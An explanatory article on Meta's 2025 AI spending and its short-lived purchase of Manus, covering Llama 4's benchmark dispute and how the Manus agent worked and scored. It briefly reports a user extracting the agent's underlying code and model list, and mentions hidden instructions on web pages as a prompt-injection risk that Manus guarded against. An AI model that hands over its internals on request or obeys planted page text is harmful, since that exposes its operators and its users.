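# Meta's purchase of Manus and its 2025 spending on AI startups, researchers and data centres

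## Why Meta was buying AI companies and researchers in 2025

Manus is a Singapore company, founded in China, that makes an AI agent, software in which a language model plans and carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, agreed to buy it at the end of December 2025 for more than $2 billion, as Smith reported in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta is dropping over $2 billion for an AI startup* (2025). That year Meta also took 49% of the data company Scale AI, hired dozens of researchers from its rivals and spent tens of billions of dollars on data centres. In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered Meta to reverse the Manus deal, and by early September Manus was running independently again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

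Meta had plenty of money and users when it began buying AI companies and researchers, but by the spring of 2025 it lacked a model as good as the best from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Its business is nearly all advertising, and *Meta wants to speed its race to 'superintelligence'* (Goldman, 2025) puts its revenue for a single quarter of 2025 at $46.6 billion. Meta also had its own foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build chatbots and other products. This family of models, called Llama, dates from February 2023. The models run Meta AI, the assistant inside Meta's apps, and outsiders can also download them under a licence that Meta wrote. The Llama 4 licence requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission, which in practice affects Meta's largest competitors.

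### Llama 4 and Behemoth

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each fragment of text passes through only a few of the network's many parallel blocks, called experts, so the model needs far less computation than its full size suggests. Maverick has 400 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses 17 billion at a time. Scout uses 17 billion out of 109 billion. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), ranked Maverick ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a broad range of tests and gave much of the credit to a third model, Behemoth, which was still in training. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active. Maverick learned partly by imitating Behemoth's outputs, a technique called distillation.

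The first complaints were about Maverick's ranking on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena uses the votes to calculate a rating for each model. Meta advertised a rating of 1417, enough for second place, but it had been earned by an "experimental chat version", not the Maverick that people could download. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the answers as longer and more heavily formatted than usual, with frequent emoticons. The experimental version fell to fifth when LMArena corrected for style. LMArena later tested the downloadable Maverick, which came 32nd.

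Maverick was better than that rank suggests. Differences in score were often marginal, and old Qwen 2.5 models ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same table. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Maverick 49 points on its combined index (50 after a change in how it marked answers), against 53 for a DeepSeek model that had twice the active parameters and cost more to use. So Llama 4 was a respectable cheap model. Its clear weakness was long text. On the fiction site Fiction.live's test of questions about layered stories, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6% at a length of 120,000 tokens (word fragments). Maverick scored 28.1% and Scout 15.6%, although Meta had advertised Scout for inputs of 10 million tokens. Meta also had no "reasoning" model yet, meaning one that works through intermediate steps before it answers, while OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba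 all did. Both gaps matter particularly for agents, which have to plan and keep track of a growing record of what they have already done.

People inside Meta explained the episode differently. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then its head of generative AI, blamed unfinished installations at the companies hosting the models and denied that his team had trained on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Both statements can be true, since a team can pick the best-scoring model for each benchmark without training on the test questions. LeCun is a more reliable source on the mood at Meta than on the engineering, because by his own account he had almost nothing to do with its language models after the first Llama. He was also starting a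 company on a rival approach when he spoke. In the same interview, summarised in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved".

Behemoth might have repaired the damage, but Meta moved its planned release from a developer event in April to June. In May the Wall Street Journal reported a further delay to "fall or later", according to Engadget's *Meta's 'Behemoth' Llama 4 model might still be months away*. Engineers were struggling to improve the model, and some staff doubted that it was enough of an advance on earlier versions to justify a release. Nusca's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025) adds that senior executives blamed the team that had built Llama 4, and that OpenAI was also having trouble improving its flagship models at the time. OpenAI's trouble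 makes the delay look less like plain incompetence, but Meta's rivals at least had reasoning models to sell in the meantime.

### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Zuckerberg responded by taking over the recruiting himself. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that he planned to hire about 50 people for a "superintelligence group" in response to the trouble with Llama 4 and Behemoth. He interviewed candidates at his houses in Lake Tahoe and Palo Alto and had desks at headquarters moved so that the new team would sit near him. The Decoder, citing the same report, said executives exchanged candidates' names around the clock in a WhatsApp chat titled "Recruiting Party". Zuckerberg also tried to buy whole companies, but failed to acquire the search company Perplexity or Safe Superintelligence, the startup of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever.

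On 30 June Zuckerberg announced a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in a memo to staff that Fortune (2025) printed in full. The division would hold all of the company's AI work: the Llama teams, the product teams, the research lab FAIR and a new lab for the next generation of models. Alexandr Wang, who had come from Scale AI as part of Meta's investment there, would lead it as chief AI officer, and Nat Friedman, the former head of the programming site GitHub, would run products. Zuckerberg named eleven researchers and engineers whom Meta had recruited, most of them from OpenAI and Google. He still promised Llama 4.1 and 4.2, but said the new lab would start separate research to get "to the frontier in the next year or so", in effect conceding that Meta was not there yet.

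The arrangement lasted seven weeks. On 19 August Wang split the division into four groups, which Glover describes in *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* (2025):

- TBD Lab, under Wang himself, trains the largest models. The letters stand for "to be determined".
- FAIR, which Meta founded in 2013, does longer-term research under Rob Fergus, with LeCun as its chief scientist until he left.
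- Products and Applied Research, under Friedman, puts the models into Meta's apps.
- MSL Infra looks after the chips, data centres and software that the other groups depend on.

Wang also dissolved AGI Foundations, the unit that had been developing Llama since May, and spread its members over FAIR, products and infrastructure. His memo did not list TBD Lab among their destinations, so the Llama 4 team would not, as a group, build its successor. FAIR lost some of its independence because Wang wanted its research to feed directly into TBD Lab's training runs. Friedman, whom the June memo had described as Wang's partner in leading the division, now reported to him. Glover counts this as the fourth overhaul of Meta's AI work in less than six months, and it coincided with a hiring freeze. Around the same time, the New York Times reported that the new team was abandoning Behemoth and starting again,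 possibly with a model that outsiders could not download. The team's first models, called Muse, appeared in April 2026.

### What Zuckerberg meant by personal superintelligence

On 30 July, between the June memo and the August reorganisation, Zuckerberg published a short statement of the purpose of these efforts, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He opens by reporting "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", slow for now, and concludes that superintelligence is in sight. He gives no example of the improvement and does not define superintelligence. Reporters' definitions differ considerably. Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Debuts Meta 'Superintelligence' Group, More Hires* (2025) applies the word to systems that do tasks "as well as or even better than humans", while Goldman reserves it for AI far smarter than people. Meta could plausibly meet the first definition years before the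 second, so the statement sets no target for measuring the spending.

Zuckerberg writes that others in the industry, whom he does not name, want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which people would live on "a dole of its output". He says Meta would instead give each person a superintelligence that knows their circumstances and goals and helps to achieve them. He expects people to spend less time in productivity software and more time creating and connecting. He also expects the main computing device to be glasses that can see what the wearer sees and hear what the wearer hears. He retreats a little from Meta's habit of giving its models away, writing that for safety reasons the company will have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

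Goldman reads the statement as a continuation of Meta's existing business, in which better products hold people's attention so that Meta can sell advertising. Mike Proulx, an analyst at the research firm Forrester whom she interviewed, thought Meta simply wanted the most powerful models and that superintelligence gave it a goal to organise around. A company that mainly wants better consumer products can build them on a model that is merely good, so it would spend on apps, devices and designers. To lead the field in models, it would need researchers and enormous amounts of computing power. Meta spent on both kinds of thing in 2025, so its purchases do not show which reading is right.

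On either reading, a system that helps people achieve their goals has to do more than talk.

### Agents, and what money can buy in AI

An employer with 200 job applications could ask a chatbot to suggest criteria for choosing among them, or tell an agent to find the ten best candidates for a particular post. The agent would open each file, run a program to extract the text from any scans, and record each applicant's experience in a spreadsheet. It would then rank the applicants and write a page explaining the ranking. At every step, a foundation model picks the next action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. Smith lists screening résumés among the Manus agent's jobs, along with planning trips and analysing share portfolios.

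The example also shows that an agent's model and the software around it can come from different companies. Manus built the software but used other companies' foundation models rather than training its own. Buying Manus would give Meta a working agent and a team that knew how to build one, but not a replacement for Llama 4.

A company that wants to catch up in AI can spend its money on four things, and most deals mix them.

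Much of the knowledge needed to train a leading model is unpublished, and the quickest way to get it is to hire someone who has done the work. Employees can resign, so a buyer usually pays them to stay as well as to join. Buying a startup mainly for its staff is called an acqui-hire, and the startup's product often shuts down soon afterwards.

**Technology** here means code, trained models and data that remain useful if the people who made them leave. It becomes outdated quickly. For example, Meta previewed its Behemoth model in April 2025 as one of the smartest in the world and was reportedly abandoning it by August.

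A company that buys a product with customers gets revenue, a brand and a record of what people use the product for, but customers who dislike the new owner can leave.

A company with enough money can add computing capacity by ordering more chips, buildings and electricity, and it doesn't risk losing them to resignation as it does researchers. But chips lose value as better ones appear, and the company can't train models without people who know how to use them.

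Zuckerberg's June memo fits this division quite well. He listed Meta's advantages as a business that could pay for more computing than smaller labs could afford and long experience with products that reach billions of people. The recruits and the new lab were meant to supply the people and the technology. He did not mention that Meta, unlike Manus with its subscribers, had hardly any experience selling AI to paying customers.

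The main deals and commitments of 2025, in order of date, were:

- June: Meta pays $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, and Wang joins Meta.
- 30 June: Zuckerberg names the first eleven recruits to Meta Superintelligence Labs.
- Early July: Fortune reports that Meta has put money into Friedman's venture capital firm to secure his move.
- July: Meta tells investors that its capital expenditure for the year, mostly on data centres, could reach $72 billion.
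- Mid-August: the Wall Street Journal counts more than 50 researchers and engineers hired from rivals.
- December: Meta buys Limitless, a small maker of wearable AI devices.
- Late December: Meta agrees to buy Manus for more than $2 billion.

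## How the Manus agent worked and how well it performed

The Manus agent took a written request and produced finished work such as a report, a spreadsheet or a website. It used other companies' models to operate a computer in the cloud. The startup behind it had made Monica, a browser extension that combined several language models. It released the agent by invitation on 6 March 2025. Examples on the launch page included a handbook for a trip to Japan, an analysis of Tesla's shares and teaching material on momentum for middle schools.

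### From request to report

Soon after Meta released Llama 4, an author at the United Nations University asked the Manus agent for a critical analysis of it, covering Meta's approach to open source, the reliability of the test results, the public reaction and why Behemoth existed only in a blog post. Within seconds the agent had opened a browser and was searching research papers, developer forums, blogs and news articles, updating an on-screen to-do list as it worked. When the author returned about fifteen minutes later, the agent had produced a detailed but flawed report.

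A request like this went first to a planner agent, which divided it into subtasks, and then to an executor agent, which carried them out. Tizkova describes this arrangement in *How Manus Uses E2B to Provide Agents With Virtual Computers*, written for E2B, which supplied the computers. Each task ran on its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on a server, with a browser, a file system and a terminal for typed commands. The Manus team had first tried Docker, which runs programs in lighter containers, but these took 10 to 20 seconds to start and lacked some functions of a full operating system. An E2B machine started in about 0.15 seconds. It could also pause while the user supplied a password or passed a "verify you are human" test.

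The executor added the result of each action to a record of the task, and the model reread the whole record before choosing the next action. Ji Yichao, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, wrote in a post, *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2025), that an average task took about 50 actions. For the Llama 4 report, the agent might open Meta's announcement, save the benchmark table to a file, run a short Python program to draw a chart, and then write the text.

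If a request involved many similar items, such as a comparison of 50 competitors, the main agent could start several sub-agents at once. It first specified the fields each had to fill in, so that their answers would fit into one spreadsheet. The agent asked the user to confirm or take over sensitive actions, partly because a malicious web page can contain hidden instructions for the model.

Manus relied on outside models for its reasoning. Within days of the launch, a user on X got the agent to output the code that ran on its virtual machine and found that it used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 29 tools and Browser Use, an open-source program for controlling a browser. Ji then confirmed most of this, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025). He said that Manus used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that his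 team had fine-tuned, or trained further for particular jobs.

Seven months later Manus no longer used any open models. In *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*, a talk from October 2025, Ji said he preferred Claude for coding, Google's Gemini for images and other media, and OpenAI's models for difficult mathematics and reasoning. Manus could choose a different model for each subtask. Open models cost nothing to license, but Ji had found the big providers could be cheaper for an agent because they were better at reusing earlier computation.

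### Context engineering

A model's context is everything it reads before it produces an answer. For an agent, this includes the instructions, the list of tools, the user's request and the record of earlier actions. Ji's team made few changes to the models and worked on the context instead, a practice known as context engineering.

He had tried the alternative at his previous startup, which trained its own models for search and for extracting information from text. Each round of training and testing took one or two weeks, and then OpenAI's GPT-3 made his models obsolete. With Manus he could release improvements within hours and benefit whenever another company produced a better model.

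Ji's main concern was the cost of rereading. An agent reads its whole record at every step but usually writes only a short command, so in Manus the input was on average about 100 times as long as the output. Most of that input is the same as in the previous step, so a provider can store its intermediate results for the repeated part in a key-value cache and do the full computation only for the new part. When Ji wrote his post in July 2025, Claude Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens of uncached input and $0.30 per million if cached.

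Suppose a task takes 50 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last, or 2.55 million in all. At the uncached price, this costs $7.65. With perfect caching, it costs $1.04, made up of $0.30 for the 100,000 new tokens and about $0.74 for the 2.45 million repeated ones. The example leaves out the price of the output and any charge for storing the cache. Caching saves even more at the prices on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, which are $8 per million tokens for ordinary input and $0.20 for cached input. The same task would cost $20.40 without caching and $1.29 with it.

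These differences add up at Manus's scale. Manus said that by 29 December 2025 its agent had processed more than 147 trillion tokens and used more than 80 million virtual computers, or roughly 1.8 million tokens per computer. If all 147 trillion had been input tokens at Claude Sonnet's July prices, they would have cost $441 million uncached and $44 million cached. The real bill depended on the mix of models and on how often the cache worked, but the uncached figure is several times the company's yearly revenue at the time. Failed tasks also use tokens, so the token count doesn't measure how often the agent succeeded.

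The provider can reuse cached work only up to the first point where the new input differs from the old. If a developer puts the current time, to the second, at the top of the instructions, the provider has to recompute everything after it at every step. Ji therefore advises developers to keep the beginning of the context fixed, add new material only at the end and never edit earlier entries.

Manus restricted which tools its agent could use at each step, because an agent with hundreds of tools is more likely to choose the wrong one. It did this without removing tools from the list. The list usually sits near the start of the context, so changing it would spoil the cache for everything that follows. Removing tools also left the record mentioning ones that were no longer listed, which confused the models and led them to invent actions.

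Manus instead kept the full list of tools and limited which ones the model could choose when it answered. A language model scores every possible next token, and software can rule out some tokens by overriding their scores, which is called masking. Most providers also let developers write the start of the model's answer. The names of all the browser tools began with "browser_", so once the software had supplied that prefix, the model could only complete the name of a browser tool. By October, Manus had also cut the list to between 10 and 20 basic functions and turned the rest into ordinary programs on the virtual machine, which the model could find and run from the command line.

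The agent used files as its longer-term memory. Some models could accept a million tokens by then, but Ji found that they often began to repeat themselves and give worse answers at around 200,000. The agent saved long material to files and kept only the file name or web address in its context, so it could open the material again if needed. If the context was still too full, the software had a model summarise the record by filling in a form, with fields such as the user's goal and the files changed. Summarising loses information permanently, so Manus sometimes saved the complete record to a file first.

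The to-do list that the United Nations University author watched was one of these files. The agent rewrote it while working, which repeated its goals at the end of the context, where the model was less likely to lose track of them. But the method was wasteful, since about a third of the actions in some tasks in the spring of 2025 were updates to the list. By October, Ji's team had given the job to a separate planner.

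Ji also recommends leaving mistakes in the record. If a developer deletes a failed action before the model tries again, the model has no evidence of the failure and can easily repeat it. Successful actions can mislead a model too, because it tends to imitate patterns in its context. When the agent reviewed 20 résumés in a row, it often took the same steps for each candidate whether or not they suited the case. Manus countered this by slightly varying the wording and format of entries in the record.

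Ji supports his advice on caching with prices, but he gives no before-and-after scores for his other techniques. He calls the whole process "Stochastic Graduate Descent", a pun on stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, because it involved much manual trial and error. His post is best read as an experienced engineer's account of what worked in one product.

### The GAIA scores

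The launch of Manus included results on GAIA, a test for general AI assistants that Yann LeCun and other researchers at Meta and the AI company Hugging Face introduced in 2023. GAIA has 466 questions that require web searches, programming and work with files, according to BestHub's *First-Hand Look at Manus*. The questions come in three levels. Level 1 questions take at most about five steps, and level 2 questions take roughly five to ten and combine several tools, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Assessing Manus*. Level 3 questions can require any number of steps and tools.

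The launch page gave these scores, with one attempt per question for Manus and for Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent:

| GAIA level | Manus | OpenAI Deep Research | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5% | 74.3% | 67.9% |
| 2 | 70.1% | 69.1% | 67.4% |
| 3 | 57.7% | 47.6% | 42.3% |

Manus led clearly at levels 1 and 3 but by only one point at level 2. The company published these figures itself and disclosed so little about the technology that outsiders could hardly check them, as The Decoder pointed out. Its chart started at 30% instead of zero, which made the lead look larger. Some press coverage overstated the results further. The Financial Express, for example, compared Manus's 86.5% with a human score of 92%, although the 86.5% was for the easiest level alone.

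Ji lost faith in GAIA after the launch, when his team found that users disliked some of the models that did well on it. He said at the October webinar that the test was "super misaligned" with what users wanted. Manus began to rely mainly on the one-to-five-star rating it requested after each completed task. It also ran automated tests in which the agent had to carry out actions as well as look things up, and had interns judge the look of websites and charts. GAIA is reasonable evidence that an agent can find an answer in several steps, but it doesn't show whether a client would accept a finished piece of work.

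### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) tested this directly, using 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, most of them from freelancers on the job site Upwork. The projects included video animation, architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent received the client's brief and the input files. A project counted as automated if a reasonable client would have accepted the agent's version as at least equal to the professional's. Three human evaluators voted on each result, and the researchers rechecked every success.

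Manus scored highest of the six agents, at 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored 2.1%, GPT-5 1.7%, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent 1.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. Manus's successful projects would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. The evaluators found poor quality in nearly half of all the agents' deliverables, and more than a third were incomplete. One common fault was delivering an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

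Manus ranked first by only one project, finishing six of the 240 (2.5%) while the runner-up finished five (2.1%). Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare the agents' work in pairs, which captures progress on projects that no agent finished. They converted the results into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, and set the human professionals at 1,000. Manus scored 509 and Grok 4 came next with 468, so evaluators would prefer Manus's work to Grok 4's about 56% of the time. The lead is a little more impressive because Manus did most of its projects in June 2025, before GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out.

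The low score may understate how useful Manus was for the work its makers advertised. The researchers left out content writing because AI systems could already do many such projects, and the agents' few successes included report writing, data retrieval and interactive charts. Manus was more likely to succeed at a market research report than at an animated advertisement.

Scale AI created the test with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Meta already owned its stake in Scale by then, and Alexandr Wang was one of the paper's five senior authors, for work he did before leaving Scale for Meta. Two months after the paper appeared, Meta agreed to buy Manus, which had come first in the test. The repeated human checks left little room to favour Manus in the marking. The setup is a more reasonable worry, because Scale built the software that some competing models used to operate a computer. GPT-5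 completed two projects with Scale's software and four with OpenHands, an outside program that works through typed commands. The researchers reported the better result, but Manus ran in its own finished product and some of its rivals did not.

Scores have since risen sharply. In July 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page listed a later version, Manus 1.6 Max, at 2.92%, equivalent to one more project than the original, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 21.3% for its Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

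Better models account for only part of the rise between 2025 and July 2026. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the testers now allowed up to 24 hours per project, compared with a default session of one hour for the computer-use models in 2025. They also installed more than 30 professional programs and added a second agent that criticised the work until the first one had fixed it. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that even a very high score would not mean that AI could take over whole professions, because the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained.

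### Was Manus only a shell?

After the discovery of Claude inside Manus, critics objected that the product was a shell, or "wrapper", around another company's model. TBPN Digest (2025) described it as Claude Sonnet with 29 tools and a browser-control program, and mocked the claim that it was the first fully autonomous agent. This description left out the Qwen models, but the objection was stronger than Manus's admirers admitted. Manus rented its models, took its browser control from an open-source project and got its virtual machines from E2B, which its engineers connected in half a day. Tizkova estimated that building the virtual machine system themselves would have taken three to five engineers several months. Any competitor could obtain the same components, and from July 2025 could also read Ji's advice on how to combine them.

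The usual reply is that combining them well is difficult. TBPN Digest itself argued that the advantage in AI was moving from models to the products around them. Test results from 2025 partly support this. On the Remote Labor Index, Manus beat the ChatGPT agent, for which OpenAI had made both the model and the surrounding software. *AgentIF-OneDay* (2026), which tested the December 2025 versions of agents on everyday tasks, put Manus first with 0.645. Genspark, another agent built on outside models, scored 0.635 and the ChatGPT agent 0.626. So a small company could match OpenAI without its own foundation model. But Genspark did nearly as well as Manus, which suggests the skill was not especially rare.

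It was also hard to preserve. Ji's team rebuilt the agent's framework five times between March and October 2025, and he said the biggest improvements came from removing parts and "trusting the model a little more". A workaround for a model's weakness loses its value when the next model doesn't have it. To prepare for this, his team tested weaker and stronger models in the same framework. If the stronger model did much better, the framework would probably benefit from future models as well. If not, the framework was holding the model back.

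Meanwhile the model makers built their own surrounding software. The testers who got 15.8% from Claude Fable 5 ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, with a few additions. The reply to the shell objection was therefore right that good surrounding software makes a large difference, but by 2026 Manus's version was no longer an obvious advantage. Manus has kept adding to its software. In Manus 2.0, released in September 2026, each agent has a computer, an email address, a phone number and a wallet, according to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体's *Manus这次，直接冲着“人”去了*.

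If the objection is correct, a buyer with its own models should pay little for the software, because its engineers could build something similar within months. The value of the purchase would then have to come from Manus's staff and customers. If the surrounding system is hard to build, the buyer avoids a long period of trial and error. It also gets the records and star ratings from a very large number of real tasks, which Ji's post didn't include, and could use them to train a model specifically for the agent's tools. Ji had advised application companies against this kind of training because doing it properly would mean becoming a model company, which Meta already was.

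Meta would still have to choose a model for the agent. Ji considered it an advantage that Manus could pick freely among models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If Meta kept that arrangement, it would pay its rivals for nearly every step the agent took. It could avoid those fees by switching to its own models, but in December 2025 that still meant Llama 4, which had weaknesses in long text and reasoning.

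## What Meta paid for Manus and what it wanted from it

Manus announced on 29 December 2025 that it was joining Meta. The companies reached an agreement in about ten days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025). The Decoder's *Meta pays $3 billion for Manus AI* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the talks began in mid-December and that Zuckerberg pushed to finish them before the new year.

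When Meta approached, Manus was looking for new investors at a valuation of about $2 billion. It might therefore have been able to raise money instead of selling, although investors had not necessarily accepted that valuation. According to The Decoder, Manus sold because it would have struggled, logistically and financially, to expand worldwide without a partner that already had a large platform.

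Accounts differ on whether the sale was complete by the end of December. Manus said in the headline of its announcement that it was "now part of Meta", while *Meta strikes a deal to acquire Manus* reported that the sale was still waiting for government approval.

### The reported price

Meta declined to disclose the terms, according to Fortune's *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025). *Meta Platforms acquisition of Manus AI*, a notice from Davis Polk, the law firm that advised Meta, gives no price either. The published figures come from news organisations, mostly citing unnamed sources.

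Bloomberg's sources valued Manus at more than $2 billion. The Wall Street Journal initially gave the same figure, and *Meta strikes a deal to acquire Manus* attributes a range of $2 billion to $3 billion to the Journal. On 31 December, The Decoder updated its article with a more detailed Journal report, which put the purchase price at $2.5 billion, plus a $500 million retention pool for employees who stay for an agreed time. RTTNews' *Meta's Manus AI Acquisition Could Reach $2.5 Bln* instead gives a total of about $2.5 billion, including the retention packages.

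These reports differ mainly on whether the $2.5 billion included the pool. The table shows both versions, each assuming a $500 million pool.

| | Pool on top of $2.5 billion | Pool within $2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the company | $2.5 billion | $2 billion |
| Total cost to Meta | $3 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Price as a multiple of yearly revenue ($125 million) | 20 | 16 |
| Price as a multiple of the April 2025 valuation ($500 million) | 5 | 4 |
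| Price compared with the valuation Manus was seeking | 25% higher | the same |

The first version is more likely, because the Journal gave separate figures for the company and the pool. In the second version, Manus's shareholders would have sold the company for no more than the valuation it was already seeking from investors. They might still have accepted, since a sale would turn all their shares into cash and a funding round usually would not.

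In its quarterly report for the period to 31 March 2026, Meta listed $2.17 billion that it still owed for acquisitions of businesses and intangible assets, compared with $159 million a year earlier. Money still owed for Manus could explain most of the increase, but the entry does not name any deal and covers other purchases too, so it does not show which version of the price is right.

Smith puts the Manus staff at roughly 100, so the pool averaged $5 million per employee. The split was probably uneven, because Meta most needed to keep the founders and the engineers who had designed the agent.

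### Manus's growth before the sale

Xiao Hong founded Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, in 2022. Its first product, the browser extension Monica, had more than ten million users by 2024 and was profitable, according to The Decoder. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, offered only about $30 million for the company that year, and Xiao refused. His team began work on the Manus agent in October 2024. The following month, the Chinese investment firm HSG and the internet company Tencent invested in Butterfly Effect, which already had backing from the venture capital firm ZhenFund.

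The agent made investors willing to pay more for Butterfly Effect. In April 2025, a month after the agent's launch, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round that valued the company at about $500 million. If Meta paid $2.5 billion, investors in that round would receive about five times their money after eight months. That price was also more than 80 times ByteDance's offer. Monica's value had not risen that much since the offer, so Meta was paying almost entirely for the agent, its customers and the people who made it.

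Manus's revenue run rate (current monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) rose from about $90 million in August to $125 million in December. Smith distinguishes the $125 million from the $100 million of annual recurring revenue that Manus announced at the same time. Recurring revenue normally counts only subscriptions, so the other $25 million probably came from customers who bought extra use. The Decoder calls the whole $125 million recurring, which makes the income sound steadier than it was. Both figures come from a blog post Manus published in mid-December, when it had an obvious interest in impressing investors and buyers.

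When sales are growing, a young company's run rate is also larger than its first-year revenue. Suppose the agent earned nothing in March 2025, and its monthly revenue then rose steadily to $7.5 million in August and $10.4 million in December. It would have brought in about $60 million that year, and the $2.5 billion price would be about 42 times that. But fast growth makes the price look much better. If the run rate had kept growing at the same percentage rate as it did between August and December, it would have reached about $335 million by the end of 2026, and the price would have been about 7.5 times that.

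Manus's costs are harder to estimate. An ordinary software company spends very little to serve one more subscriber, but Manus had to pay for models and virtual computers every time its agent did a task. At Claude Sonnet's cached price, its tokens would have cost $44 million, nearly three-quarters of its estimated $60 million in revenue, although the real bill could have been much lower or higher. A buyer should therefore pay less per dollar of revenue for Manus than for a typical software company growing as fast.

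### What Meta said it would do

Meta said in its announcement that it would continue to run and sell the Manus service, which it said already met the daily needs of "millions of users and businesses". It also planned to use Manus to put general-purpose agents into its consumer and business products, including the Meta AI assistant. Xiao told customers that joining Meta would give Manus a stronger foundation "without changing how Manus works or how decisions are made". Manus would still offer subscriptions through its own app and website, and would stay in Singapore.

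Both purposes required the same people. About 100 employees were running a fast-growing service, and *Meta strikes a deal to acquire Manus* reports that most of the engineers and executives would work on combining Manus's technology with Meta's services. Meta said little about how they would do this. It would have had to hire more people or accept slower work on the product subscribers were paying for.

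Meta's ownership also complicated Manus's dealings with Microsoft, which would now be relying on a competitor for a feature it had recently tested on Windows 11. The feature let users right-click on their files and have Manus build a website from them.

Smith wrote that the Manus team would join Meta's broader AI organisation. The Journal later reported, though, that Xiao would be a vice president reporting to Javier Olivan, Meta's chief operating officer, and not to Alexandr Wang. This put Manus outside Meta Superintelligence Labs, which includes Nat Friedman's products group. The Decoder concludes that Meta saw Manus as a product rather than a research project. That is a sensible reading, and it makes it unlikely that Meta bought the company to help train its next model.

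### From January to June 2026

Zuckerberg gave a more specific purpose on 28 January 2026, when he and Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, presented the company's results to investors. Neither mentioned Manus in their prepared remarks, but Zuckerberg brought it up while answering a question about how Meta's spending would pay off, according to the transcript of Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026). He said that many businesses already paid for Manus to improve their results, and that Meta would build "that kind of thing" into the tools companies use to manage their advertising and their presence on its apps. He expected this to help them get more from Meta's existing products and to add new lines of business.

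The December announcement had promised agents for consumers and businesses, but Zuckerberg's example was only about businesses. On the same call he also discussed personal agents, but did not connect them with Manus. He said that much of their value would come from what Meta knew about each user's history, interests and relationships.

Another answer Zuckerberg gave that day fits the purchase less well. An analyst asked whether Meta needed a leading general-purpose model of its own. He replied that Meta could design the products it wanted because it controlled the underlying technology, and guessed that the most advanced models would not always be available to everyone through an API (an interface that lets one company's software use another's model). By this reasoning, the product Meta had just bought had a serious weakness, because a rival could stop supplying Manus with models. Meta would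 then have to run the agent on its own models, which were not yet good enough.

Meta was already working on other AI tools for businesses. In the last quarter of 2025 it began testing an assistant that helps advertisers with their campaigns and account problems. It also offered Business AIs, which answer customers' questions for companies in Meta's messaging apps. In January, people in Mexico and the Philippines were having more than a million conversations a week with them.

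By the next call, on 29 April, the assistant was available to all eligible advertisers on the Meta tools that supported it. Li said in Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that common account problems were being solved at a 20% higher rate. The Business AIs were having more than ten million conversations a week. Meta had extended them to more of Latin America, Indonesia and other parts of Asia and the Pacific, so much of the increase could have come from wider availability rather than better software. Most businesses still used them for free. Zuckerberg also described plans for a personal agent and a business agent that would work together.

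Neither he nor Li credited Manus with any of this. When an analyst asked about Manus's strategic importance, its role in Meta's agents and the state of the deal, Li replied that Meta was "still working through the details" and had no update. She had good reason to be brief, because two days earlier China's planning agency, the NDRC, had prohibited the acquisition and ordered the companies to undo it (Zhou, 2026, *The Meta-Manus deal*). In June Meta began separating Manus's operations and data from its own, so the two companies had evidently connected at least some of their systems.

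Manus had spent only four months with Meta when the order came, and Chinese officials were examining the deal for most of that time. Li's silence about Manus is therefore weak evidence about what the team could have built with another year, but it does mean that the business results she reported in April can't be counted as a return on the purchase.

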